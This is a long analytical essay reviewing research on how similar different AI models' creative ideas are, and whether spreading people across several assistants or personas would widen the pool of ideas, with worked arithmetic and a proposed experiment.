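Suppose two library residents working alone have a 5 per cent chance of proposing the same idea. If each instead takes a suggestion from the same assistant 40 per cent of the time, both do so 16 per cent of the time. If two of the assistant's suggestions match half the time, and all other pairs of ideas still match 5 per cent of the time, the residents' chance of proposing the same idea rises to about 12 per cent (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.05).

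Suppose each resident uses a different assistant. If the two assistants' suggestions match only 5 per cent of the time, the overall chance of a match falls back to 5 per cent and the narrowing disappears. If the suggestions still match half the time, the chance stays at 12 per cent and the second assistant does not reduce the narrowing. An experiment with a single assistant would find 12 per cent in both cases.

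## How different are the ideas that different assistants give?

A second assistant helps only if its suggestions differ from the first one's. Several research teams have therefore given the same requests to many models and compared the answers. Different models' answers are usually more alike than different people's, but researchers disagree about how much more, largely because they disagree about how to measure similarity.

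### People and models on creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, the models and people had to list creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they had to write a chain of up to 20 words from a starting word, such as "candle" or "bear", adding whichever word came to mind next. In the Divergent Association Task, they had to name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

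Models from the same developer might be alike because they share a design or training data, so for the main comparison Wenger and Kenett used seven models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3. For each prompt, they combined all of a person's or model's answers into one text and computed its embedding. They then measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between each pair of people and each pair of models.

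| Test | Mean distance between models | Mean distance between people | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| Alternate Uses Task, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |

These differences are large. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 2.2 means that a typical pair of people gives answers that are further apart than those of about 99 per cent of pairs of models. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's. On a measure of how far answers stray from the prompt, models scored slightly higher than people on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow.

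Similar phrasing could make models look alike even when their ideas differ. Wenger and Kenett therefore repeated the analysis of the Alternate Uses Task with only the one-word answers, such as "doorstop" for a book. They emphasise that models were still more alike than people. But the gap in mean distance halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, so the form of the answers may explain much of the original difference. One-word answers could also be unrepresentative of the ideas that people and models gave.

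The reported p-values are extremely small, but the tests treat every pair of models as separate evidence. The seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are for models in general. The human data seem more reliable. The people recruited online might have secretly used AI, but their answers were about as varied as those other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common.

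Wenger and Kenett also tried different standing instructions for the models. When they asked for novel, original and bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the mean distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and soulless also raised it a little, to 0.492.

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), the journal version, appeared in March 2026. According to Dolan, it also covers 22 models and 102 people. The models in the 2025 version are now several generations old.

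### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. These are closer to what people usually ask an assistant than a request for unusual uses of a fork. The researchers had 25 models answer each request 50 times and compared the answers' embeddings.

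Answers from the same model were very similar. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some also shared wording. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

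Jiang and colleagues use the term "Artificial Hivemind" to describe how each model repeats itself and different models give similar responses. They warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

### Why a similarity of 0.8 needs a baseline

Answers to the same request score well above zero even when their ideas differ, so a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that.

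Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from 43 models' answers, which Jiang's team shared with them. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas with a clustering algorithm in one version and with a language model that read and labelled the answers in the other. The typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas comes from these pairs. The share of pairs that scored above 0.8 was 32 per cent with clustering and 20 per cent with labelling.

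A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs of answers with different ideas.

However, that 61 per cent describes pairs of answers from the same model. Answers from different models had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, and the bottom of that range is almost exactly where scores for different ideas begin. The least similar pairs of models could therefore have been giving mostly different ideas, while the most similar pairs probably repeated each other often. The critique weakens the evidence that different models give similar ideas more than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

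Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors for time and found a river in 80.5 per cent of their own 750 answers from newer models and in 90.2 per cent of the 2,150 answers from Jiang's 43 models. Many of the rarer metaphors came from answers that listed several for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers in the newer sample that were built around one metaphor, 85 per cent used a river, and the effective number of ideas fell from 6.2 to 1.9. A writer who got a river from one assistant would most likely get a river from another.

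However, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, food and the internet. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might use it often too, but neither team measured how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from people online but left the results out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

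A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* keeps the main measurements but interprets some of them more cautiously. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original paper described the time metaphors as "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. But weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the answers that Jiang's team shared. The revised caption describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. This is a weaker claim, because such a plot leaves out most of the differences between texts.

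The revision also adds that answers to unrelated requests are "not a matched baseline". The original concluded that developers need to change how they train models, while the revision gives a larger role to methods that work after training, such as different ways of sampling answers. The revision still contains no human answers to the same requests.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares answers without embeddings by limiting each answer to a single word. It covers 105 models from more than twenty developers, including recent versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Parikh gave most of them 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and ran each prompt eight times. Answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring plurals and variant spellings.

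The answers were very uniform. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of the tools and "rose" 92 per cent of the flowers. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The most common answer made up 58 per cent of the total in the median category and at least 80 per cent in 28 of the 96 categories. Virtues were the least uniform category, with "honesty" at 23 per cent.

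For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with people, using earlier surveys in which American students listed examples. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers but 36 per cent of the students' first answers. For trees, 31 per cent of students began with "oak". Two answers drawn at random would both be "oak" about 90 per cent of the time for models and 10 per cent of the time for people.

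Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The human answers came from students in around 2004, a narrow section of the population, so a broader sample would probably have been even more varied. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give just one.

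Answers about countries were the clearest exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, but it appeared in only two of the models' 820 answers. The rest were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries. People who live in the same place share a lot of context, which can make their answers to some questions more alike than the models' answers.

Unusual answers were often the same too. Among models that didn't answer "ketchup" when asked for a condiment, 91 per cent of the answers were "mustard". In an earlier round, Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. They named twelve different fruits, three times as many as when the prompt asked for any fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. Several assistants asked for something original may therefore give the same answer.

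One-word answers are a poor substitute for plans, since two proposals for author talks can share a headline and differ in almost everything else. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller ideas by giving five models from different developers 81 design problems, such as how to improve an irrigation system or promote diversity in a university. Prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas produced more novel answers, often more novel than those from prompts based on elaborate creativity methods. But the models' ideas stayed similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. The study measured similarity with embeddings and had no human ideas for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from answering the same design problem.

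### Changing the tool or the wording

Two people using the same assistant rarely word a request the same way. If different wording were enough to produce different ideas, there would be little need for several assistants. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, compared the effect of rewording a request with the effect of switching models.

The test used Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. For a fish beginning with S, they might say "salmon" or "swordfish". Raghavan gave 25 such problems to six small open models. Each model answered eleven versions of the prompt at three temperatures, making 33 variants per model.

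For each variant, Raghavan estimated how likely the model was to give each answer and ranked the answers by likelihood. The distance between two variants is the smallest amount of probability that must move between answers in one variant for its ranking to stop conflicting with the other's, averaged over both directions. Suppose one variant produces "salmon" 50 per cent of the time, "swordfish" 30 per cent and "snapper" 20 per cent. Another produces "swordfish" 45 per cent of the time, "salmon" 35 per cent and "snapper" 20 per cent. Moving 5 percentage points from "swordfish" to "salmon" in the second variant ties them at 40 per cent, which removes the conflict. Moving 10 points from "salmon" to "swordfish" in the first variant does the same. The distance is the average of the two, 7.5 points.

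Switching models changed the rankings more than rewording the prompt did. A clustering algorithm used only these distances to sort all 198 variants into six groups. The groups matched the six models exactly, even though some prompts asked for answers that nobody else would think of.

The rewordings were ones a user might easily make. A long description of the user's tastes and circumstances could change the answers more. The models were also small, and some of their differences may have been errors. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 per cent. Raghavan also counted "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, so consistent spelling habits could have made the models easier to tell apart.

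### Less varied than people, more varied than one model

Raghavan compared differences between models with differences within one model, while Wenger and Kenett's study and Parikh's compared models with people. These results are compatible because different models can be more varied than repeated answers from one model and still less varied than a group of people.

For example, suppose that two suggestions match 50 per cent of the time if they come from the same assistant, 35 per cent if they come from different assistants, and 5 per cent if two residents think of them without AI. As before, each resident takes an assistant's suggestion 40 per cent of the time. The chance that two residents propose the same idea is then about 12 per cent if they share an assistant, about 10 per cent if they use different ones (0.16 × 0.35 + 0.84 × 0.05), and 5 per cent if neither uses AI. Using different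 assistants therefore removes only a third of the narrowing. These numbers are invented, but their order matches the evidence.

One of Jiang and colleagues' measurements gives the same intermediate result. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 answers from their 25 models and picked the 50 that were most alike. If every model had kept to its own ideas, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models had been indistinguishable, the 50 would have come from about 22. The actual average was about eight, so the models overlapped a good deal, but it still mattered which one a person used.

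Models can differ from the consensus by having an unusual favourite answer or by giving more varied answers, and only the first gives people much reason to switch assistants. In Parikh's study, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while other models tended towards cheddar. Some models, such as WizardLM-2, gave a wide range of answers at the usual temperature but moved close to the consensus when Parikh set it to zero. Two people who both use a model like WizardLM-2 may already get different answers. If they both used Claude Fable 5, they would both get gouda, so a model like that adds to the range of ideas only if some people use it and others use something else.

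It is less clear whether people need to switch to a different company's assistant. Wenger and Kenett found that five of Meta's Llama models differed from one another almost as much as models from different developers did, with mean distances of 0.441 and 0.445. But the two Llama models Raghavan tested looked more alike than other pairs. Parikh tested many more models and found that those from the same family shared rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. Models from different companies probably add some variety, but the company's name is only a rough guide to how much.

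### Shared training data

One likely reason for the similarity is that developers train their models on much the same internet text. heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports that Wenger suspects this. The text may also be becoming more alike. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024), a page from Wenger's research group at Duke University, explains that people post AI-generated text online, where other developers collect it for training. Jiang and colleagues mention the same possibility but say the causes remain unclear, because companies keep the details of their training private.

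Parikh found more direct evidence in open models whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The four models that had only been pretrained already favoured the answers that assistants usually give. Parikh took about six popular answers in each category and checked which one each of these models gave the highest probability. This was the assistants' most common answer in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

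Word frequency alone can't explain why the models' answers are so similar. When asked for a vegetable, models answered "carrot" 92 per cent of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, though "potato" is the more common word. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have taken 12 per cent on average rather than 63 per cent. Perhaps models learn which example people treat as typical of a category, which isn't always the one they write about most, but Parikh didn't test this.

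### Post-training

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety a single model loses in post-training. Parikh asked whether the model also becomes more similar to other models.

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. In OLMo 3.1, an open model, the share of answers that matched the assistants' most common answer rose from 23 to 54 per cent at this step, then stayed between 57 and 58 per cent through the later steps. Part of the rise reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Fine-tuning also made the usual answer more likely relative to the alternatives, but it didn't increase the number of categories in which that answer ranked first. So pretraining appears to supply many of the shared preferences, and post-training appears to strengthen them.

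"Serendipity" followed a different path. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word. After fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, although it appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples. Later training reduced its share to 2 per cent. These results show that fine-tuning can make a model favour the word, but they don't explain why it is so common in commercial assistants.

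Post-training doesn't have to make models alike. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share the same original pretraining, but one gave much less conventional answers. On average, its answers were about a third as likely as the other version's to appear among other models' answers. About two-thirds of this gap, measured on Parikh's logarithmic scale, disappeared at a temperature of zero, so the newer training had mostly widened the range of answers rather than changed the most likely ones.

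How companies run their finished models also matters. Many assistants can generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. Parikh found that 22 of the 25 models that let users turn this reasoning off gave more conventional answers when it was on.

### One model that pools everyone's knowledge

Deng and colleagues offer another explanation. If they are right, people start from the different things they each know, while every new conversation with an assistant starts from the same blended knowledge in its model.

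Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ideas for ten fitness products each and ran 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of field, psychological need and product form, while GPT-4o's covered 89. Each person and each session added new categories at almost exactly the same rate, about 1.02 per idea. The sessions differed from people mainly in where they started. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 9.0 combinations on average, and GPT-4o's covered 6.0. The gap was wider with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

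If the model holds varied knowledge but always starts in the same place, giving each session a different starting point should make its ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues gave each session a persona drawn at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding or an award-winning ink chemist. The pool of ideas then covered 208 combinations, as many as the people's ideas did. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the figure only to 164, perhaps because people often write about them together.

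The random personas also made each session narrower, with only 0.88 new categories per idea. The pool still became more diverse because the sessions differed more from one another.

This is good evidence that the model's default starting point, not a lack of knowledge, causes much of the narrowing in this task. But personas may not always solve the problem. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, simulated writers with personas were still much less varied than real ones, though the two teams used different tasks and measured diversity differently.

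Deng and colleagues' explanation concerns separate sessions with one model, but it could extend to different models. If several developers train their assistants on much the same writing, the assistants will tend to have similar starting points. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and got the same ranking of conditions. But they analysed each model separately, so they didn't measure how much the starting points of different companies' models overlap.

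## Would spreading people across several assistants widen the pool?

Ideas from different assistants tend to differ more than ideas from the same one, but how much a population gains from this also depends on how people divide themselves among assistants.

### The arithmetic of a mixed pool

Suppose each person takes one idea from one assistant. If 85 per cent of people use one assistant, the chance that two people picked at random both use it is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. Squaring every assistant's share and adding up the results gives *H*, the chance that the two people use the same assistant, whichever it is. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

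If the two people share an assistant, the average distance between their ideas is the within-model distance. If they don't, it is the between-model distance. The mean pairwise distance of the whole pool is therefore:

pool distance = *H* × within-model distance + (1 − *H*) × between-model distance

The table uses invented distances of 0.5 within a model and 0.7 between models.

| How people divide themselves | *H* | Pool distance |
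|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one assistant | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One assistant has 85%, three have 5% each | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Two assistants have 50% each | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Four assistants have 25% each | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Ten assistants have 10% each | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Spreading people across assistants can add at most the difference between the two distances, which is 0.2 in this example. Two equally popular assistants provide half of that gain, four provide three-quarters and ten provide nine-tenths. A few assistants are therefore enough if people use them evenly, but four assistants with one dominant add less diversity than two equally popular ones. A small minority still has more effect than its size suggests. If everyone uses one assistant and 5 per cent of people then switch to another, nearly one pair of people in ten (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) draws on two assistants.

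Real assistants differ in within-model distance, which is how much one assistant's answers differ from each other. The most popular assistant's distance matters most, because most pairs of people who share an assistant share that one. If its answers already vary a lot, moving people to other assistants widens the pool less.

People also have ideas of their own. In the earlier library example, both residents took an assistant's suggestion in only 16 per cent of pairs, and the choice of assistant matters mainly for those pairs. Both the narrowing and any gain from using several assistants should therefore be several times smaller among users than in a pool of ideas taken directly from AI.

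### How people divide themselves now

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app and web use, estimated that at the end of May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of AI assistant users worldwide, Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude had 10.3 per cent. According to Digital Today, every other assistant had less than 5 per cent. These shares give an *H* of about 0.3, close to the 0.25 that four assistants with equal shares would give.

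By that measure, people are already well spread across assistants, but it probably counts anyone who uses two assistants twice, however rarely they open one of them. Sensor Tower's monthly counts were 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, and each assistant's share is consistent with dividing its count by a total of about 2.4 billion.

Counting sessions gives a very different result. ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). *H* is then about two-thirds, however the other five chatbots split the rest.

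The two estimates come from different companies and months, but both could be right, because people use ChatGPT more heavily. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average ChatGPT user spent about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Sessions are probably the better guide to where ideas come from, since someone who opens Gemini once a month gets few ideas from it. If *H* is two-thirds, people currently get a third of the possible gain from spread, and dividing their sessions evenly among four assistants would raise this to three-quarters. If *H* is 0.3, they already get most of the possible gain.

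Many people use more than one assistant. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that, in the same survey, 44 per cent of adults said they ever use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini and 17 per cent Copilot. The percentages for these three and four less popular chatbots add up to 116, which averages more than two chatbots per user.

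In *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, a survey by the chatbot developer Inflection AI, respondents had regularly used 4.2 chatbots on average, but the median respondent used only one every day. PYMNTS (2026) similarly found that heavy users try several assistants, while mainstream and light users tend to settle on fewer.

Having several assistants doesn't necessarily spread people's ideas, because people may choose an assistant by task. If all four library residents used ChatGPT for library ideas and Gemini for holiday plans, each would have two assistants, but *H* would be 1 for both tasks. The available figures don't suggest that people divide their assistants so strictly by task. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 70 per cent of AI users turned to ChatGPT for learning and 60 per cent to Gemini, so at least 30 per cent used both for learning.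 For shopping, the figures were 60 per cent for ChatGPT and 57 per cent for Gemini.

People may also end up using different assistants because they own different phones. Among users of dedicated AI platforms, 73 per cent of those with Android phones reported using Gemini, compared with 49 per cent of those with iPhones. PYMNTS attributes the gap more to default placement than to active preference.

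### Four companies' models in one pool

The best direct measurement of a mixed pool comes from Terwiesch and colleagues, who asked models for new products that college students could buy for $50 or less. Each model produced 2,000 ideas in batches of 100, from which the researchers drew 100 ideas at random. They also built a mixed pool with 25 ideas from each of four companies' models. For comparison, they used ideas that business students proposed in 2021, before AI assistants were common.

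| Source of the product ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 (Google) | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 0.682 |

Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that the mixed pool was as good as the students'. The difference of 0.010 wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two were equal. The mixed pool's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was 0.007, which could easily be chance.

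The formula also lets us estimate the average distance between ideas from different companies' models, which the paper doesn't report. With 25 ideas from each of the four models, about 24 per cent of pairs come from the same model, and their average distance is 0.736. For the overall average to be 0.763, the other 76 per cent of pairs must average about 0.77. This is only an estimate from published averages, but it is almost the same as the distance between two students' ideas.

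However, most of the models already gave such varied ideas that using several assistants would have added little. Moving everyone from GPT-4 Turbo to an even spread across the four models would have raised the pool distance by only 0.007. Starting from Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same change would have raised it by 0.081 and closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap with the students. Users of OpenAI's o3-mini would have gained even more, because that model kept proposing desk organisers and scored only 0.495.

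A repetitive model can still be useful in a mixture. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ideas were the most alike of the four models', but the mixed pool that included them scored higher than any of the other three models alone. If few people use it, a model that always suggests water bottles adds variety to a pool of desk organisers.

This comparison had no human users, so it measures what the models proposed rather than what people would have done with the proposals. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more similar to each other or less so. The largest problem is that the models produced their ideas in batches.

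### One idea per conversation

When a model writes a hundred ideas in one conversation, its input includes the ideas it has already proposed. Having a desk organiser on that list may make it less likely to suggest another. A new conversation with another user usually starts without that history, so the model can suggest the desk organiser again.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. The mean pairwise distance between ideas was 0.679 when the model produced them in batches. It fell to 0.452, the lowest of any method they tried, when the model produced one idea in each of many separate sessions. Deng and colleagues' separate sessions also tended to start in the same place.

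Separate sessions are closer to how separate people use an assistant, so the score of 0.452 is probably a better guide to a shared assistant's effect than 0.679. It also leaves much more room for improvement. But nobody has published the distance between different companies' models in one-idea sessions. People would gain almost nothing by switching if every model starts with a desk organiser, but they could gain a great deal if each starts with a different product.

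The table shows how much the result depends on the missing between-model distance. It uses three possible values, the highest being the 0.77 estimated from the batches, and assumes that every company's model is as repetitive across sessions as GPT-4o.

| Assumed distance between models | Everyone uses one assistant | Sessions divided as now (*H* = 0.67) | Four equal assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
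| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

In Parikh's census of one-word answers, many models had the same favourite answer, which suggests that the top row may be closer to the truth than the bottom one. But models have more room to differ on products than on trees or tools, so the middle row is also plausible. Even in the bottom row, four equally used assistants don't reach the students' 0.773, because a quarter of pairs still share a repetitive assistant.

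Real users would probably do better than these figures, because they don't all send the same request. They mention their own circumstances and often start with a problem they have noticed. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o alone a hundred students' ideas and asked for different solutions to the same problems. The resulting pool scored 0.739. People who bring their own problems to a shared assistant may therefore preserve much of the pool's variety without switching to another one.

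A company that wants a varied pool can also ask for more ideas. As the number of GPT-4o ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. Asking for more helps less when each person in a population asks for a few suggestions and acts on one, because nobody would ever see most of the thousand ideas.

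### Personas within one model

If assistants widen the pool by starting from different places, one model with many different personas might do the same. The formula still applies, with each persona counting as an assistant, and there is no practical limit to the number of personas. Twenty equally common personas give an *H* of 0.05, while four companies can't get below 0.25, even if they are equally popular.

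In the product study, random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised GPT-4o's score from 0.679 to 0.757. Four companies' models together scored 0.763, only slightly higher, although GPT-4o started out less varied. Random design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, raised the score to 0.735. Random Shakespeare sonnets raised it only to 0.686, so the random additions may need some connection to the task.

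Wan and Kalman, in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether this variety remains when people use the ideas. They repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with more varied suggestions. They had GPT-4o write 30 three-sentence plots as each of ten personas. One persona, Carlos from the Caribbean, liked comedy, and one of his plots had characters communicating with aliens through balloon animals.

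Plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.4 on a 100-point scale, and plots by different personas averaged 82.9. With ten equal personas, the formula gives 83.4 for the whole pool. Thirty plots written without personas, using Doshi and Hauser's original prompt, scored 91.0. But the plots without personas came from an older model in separate runs, while each persona wrote its plots in one batch, so the personas may not account for the whole difference.

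Wan and Kalman then had 97 people in Britain write short stories under the same three conditions as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, with plots drawn at random from the 300. The stories' average similarity to the centre of their pool was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one AI plot and 90.2 with up to five. In the original experiment, access to one AI plot had raised this measure by 0.87 points, and access to up to five had raised it by 0.72.

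The new differences were not significant, and the study had only about a 55 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as those observed. However, its standard errors make an increase of more than about 0.6 points unlikely in either condition. This is reasonable evidence that varied plots avoided most of the narrowing that Doshi and Hauser found. There is weaker evidence that varied plots made stories more varied than unassisted ones. One analysis of pairs found this effect for writers with one plot, but it was no longer significant when Wan and Kalman used a single average for each story.

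The experiment had no group that received ordinary, similar plots, so the main comparison is with different writers in another experiment. It also didn't measure whether the varied plots improved individual stories as the original ones had. If they didn't, writers might prefer the ordinary assistant.

Personas don't always widen the pool of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed business ideas that GPT-4 had produced for an earlier study by Boussioux and colleagues. In all four comparisons, ideas from random personas were more alike than ideas from the basic prompt. For one set of business problems, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. More eccentric personas, including Martians, led to product ideas that were further from the students' ideas but still clustered together.

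Giving one model different personas seems able to produce as much variety as using several companies' models, at least for product ideas. It may also be easier, because a company could give each user a different starting point without asking anyone to switch assistants. But the results depend heavily on the personas, and everyone would still rely on one company to choose them. None of these studies combined personas with several companies' models, though the combination might work better than either alone.

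### Are all assistants "the same neighbor"?

Dong and Yakura argue that using different companies' assistants would not restore diversity, because different models give such similar answers. They compare reliance on one family of models to a group in which everyone is connected to the same persuasive neighbour. Using models from several companies, they say, in effect still connects everyone to the same neighbour.

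They support this with the similarity between models in *Artificial Hivemind*, which Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline makes less conclusive. They also found that their own simulated pools were all narrower than the human ones. But each simulated pool came from one of three families of models, and they never combined the three. A combined pool could still be wide if the separate pools differed enough from one another.

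Their published averages allow a rough check, because in a large pool the average similarity between two items is about the square of the items' average similarity to the pool's centre. By this rule, two metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of about 0.31 for Claude, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, compared with about 0.17 for metaphors from two unassisted human writers.

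If metaphors from different models differed as much as those of two unassisted people, a pool drawn equally from the three models would have an average similarity of about 0.24. That is clearly better than Claude's 0.31, the best score for a single model, but worse than the 0.21 for human writers who had received AI metaphors. For the pool to match the unassisted writers, metaphors from different models would need a similarity of only about 0.07, so they would have to differ much more than two people's do.

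Dong and Yakura are therefore probably right that mixing these simulated writers wouldn't restore human diversity, but their results don't rule out a smaller benefit. The results are also limited evidence about real users, since all the people who wrote with AI used GPT-4o.

### Writers with different assistants

No published experiment seems to have compared people who all share one assistant with people spread across several. The closest is *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), in which people in the United States and Britain wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, with five minutes for each. The analysis covers 247 people who wrote two usable essays.

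One group worked without AI. A second group had one assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, chosen at random for each person. A third group had both at once, each with a different role. On creative essays, for example, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on craft and structure. The assistants gave brief feedback on what people had written and could answer questions.

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to extract each essay's main points, then measured how similar those points were across writers. They also had GPT-5.2 score the essays for quality on a five-point scale.

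| Condition | Similarity of main points | Gain in quality over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant, Claude or GPT | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Both assistants, with different roles | 0.737 | 0.23 |

The group with one assistant was spread across two companies' models, so about half of its pairs would have used different ones. Its ideas still became significantly more alike than those of people without AI. Spreading people across two assistants therefore did not prevent narrowing in this experiment, though it may have reduced it.

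The published results can't show whether they did, because they don't separate pairs who shared an assistant from pairs who didn't. If the choice of assistant made no difference, both kinds of pair would have a similarity of 0.748. If pairs with different assistants were as dissimilar as pairs without AI, their similarity would be 0.735, and pairs who shared an assistant would have a similarity of about 0.761. Kumar and colleagues could check this with their existing essays, although the sample may be too small for a clear answer.

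The group with both assistants is an example of exposure. Everyone in it had the same two sources, but their ideas were about as varied as those of people without AI. The difference in variety between this group and the group with one assistant narrowly missed statistical significance. It could also have come from the assistants' different roles, since no group had two assistants with the same role or one assistant that played both roles.

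Another possibility is that people with two assistants took less of their advice. They more often reported feeling overwhelmed or confused, and one complained that suggestions popping up from both made it harder to focus. Their essays also improved slightly less, though this difference could be due to chance. If people kept their own ideas because the advice was distracting, a single distracting assistant might have had the same effect.

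### An experiment that would settle the question

The simplest test would randomly assign each participant to one of four companies' assistants or to no AI. Everyone would work alone on the same problem, such as how to bring more people into a library. Researchers would compare the ideas of people who used the same assistant with those of people who used different ones. Because the participants never meet, researchers could combine their ideas afterwards in any proportions, including the assistants' current market shares, without needing separate groups for shared and mixed use.

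Spreading people across assistants would have no benefit if users of different assistants had ideas as similar as those of people who shared one. If their ideas were as varied as those of people without AI, splitting people equally among four assistants would remove three-quarters of the narrowing. A result between the two seems most likely, and measuring it would supply the between-model distance missing from the formula.

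Participants should start new conversations and word their own requests, since batches of ideas from a fixed prompt are misleading. Researchers should keep rewards the same in every group, because Jo and Raghavan found that rewarding originality changes how people use AI. They should also include several problems, since a single topic on which the models happen to agree, such as metaphors for time, could make spreading people across assistants look useless.

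Two more groups would help explain the result. In one, everybody would use the same company's model, but each person's copy would have a different hidden persona. This would compare variety within a model with variety between companies' models. In the other, each person would see suggestions from two companies' models without assigned roles, and their results would be compared with those of people who saw the same number of suggestions from one model. This would separate the effect of adding a second company's model from the effects of different roles and extra advice.

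Raters who don't know which assistant each participant used should sort the ideas into categories, so that the result doesn't depend only on embeddings. They should also rate quality, since a wider pool of poor ideas would be little use. The analysis should treat participants, not pairs of participants, as the independent observations.

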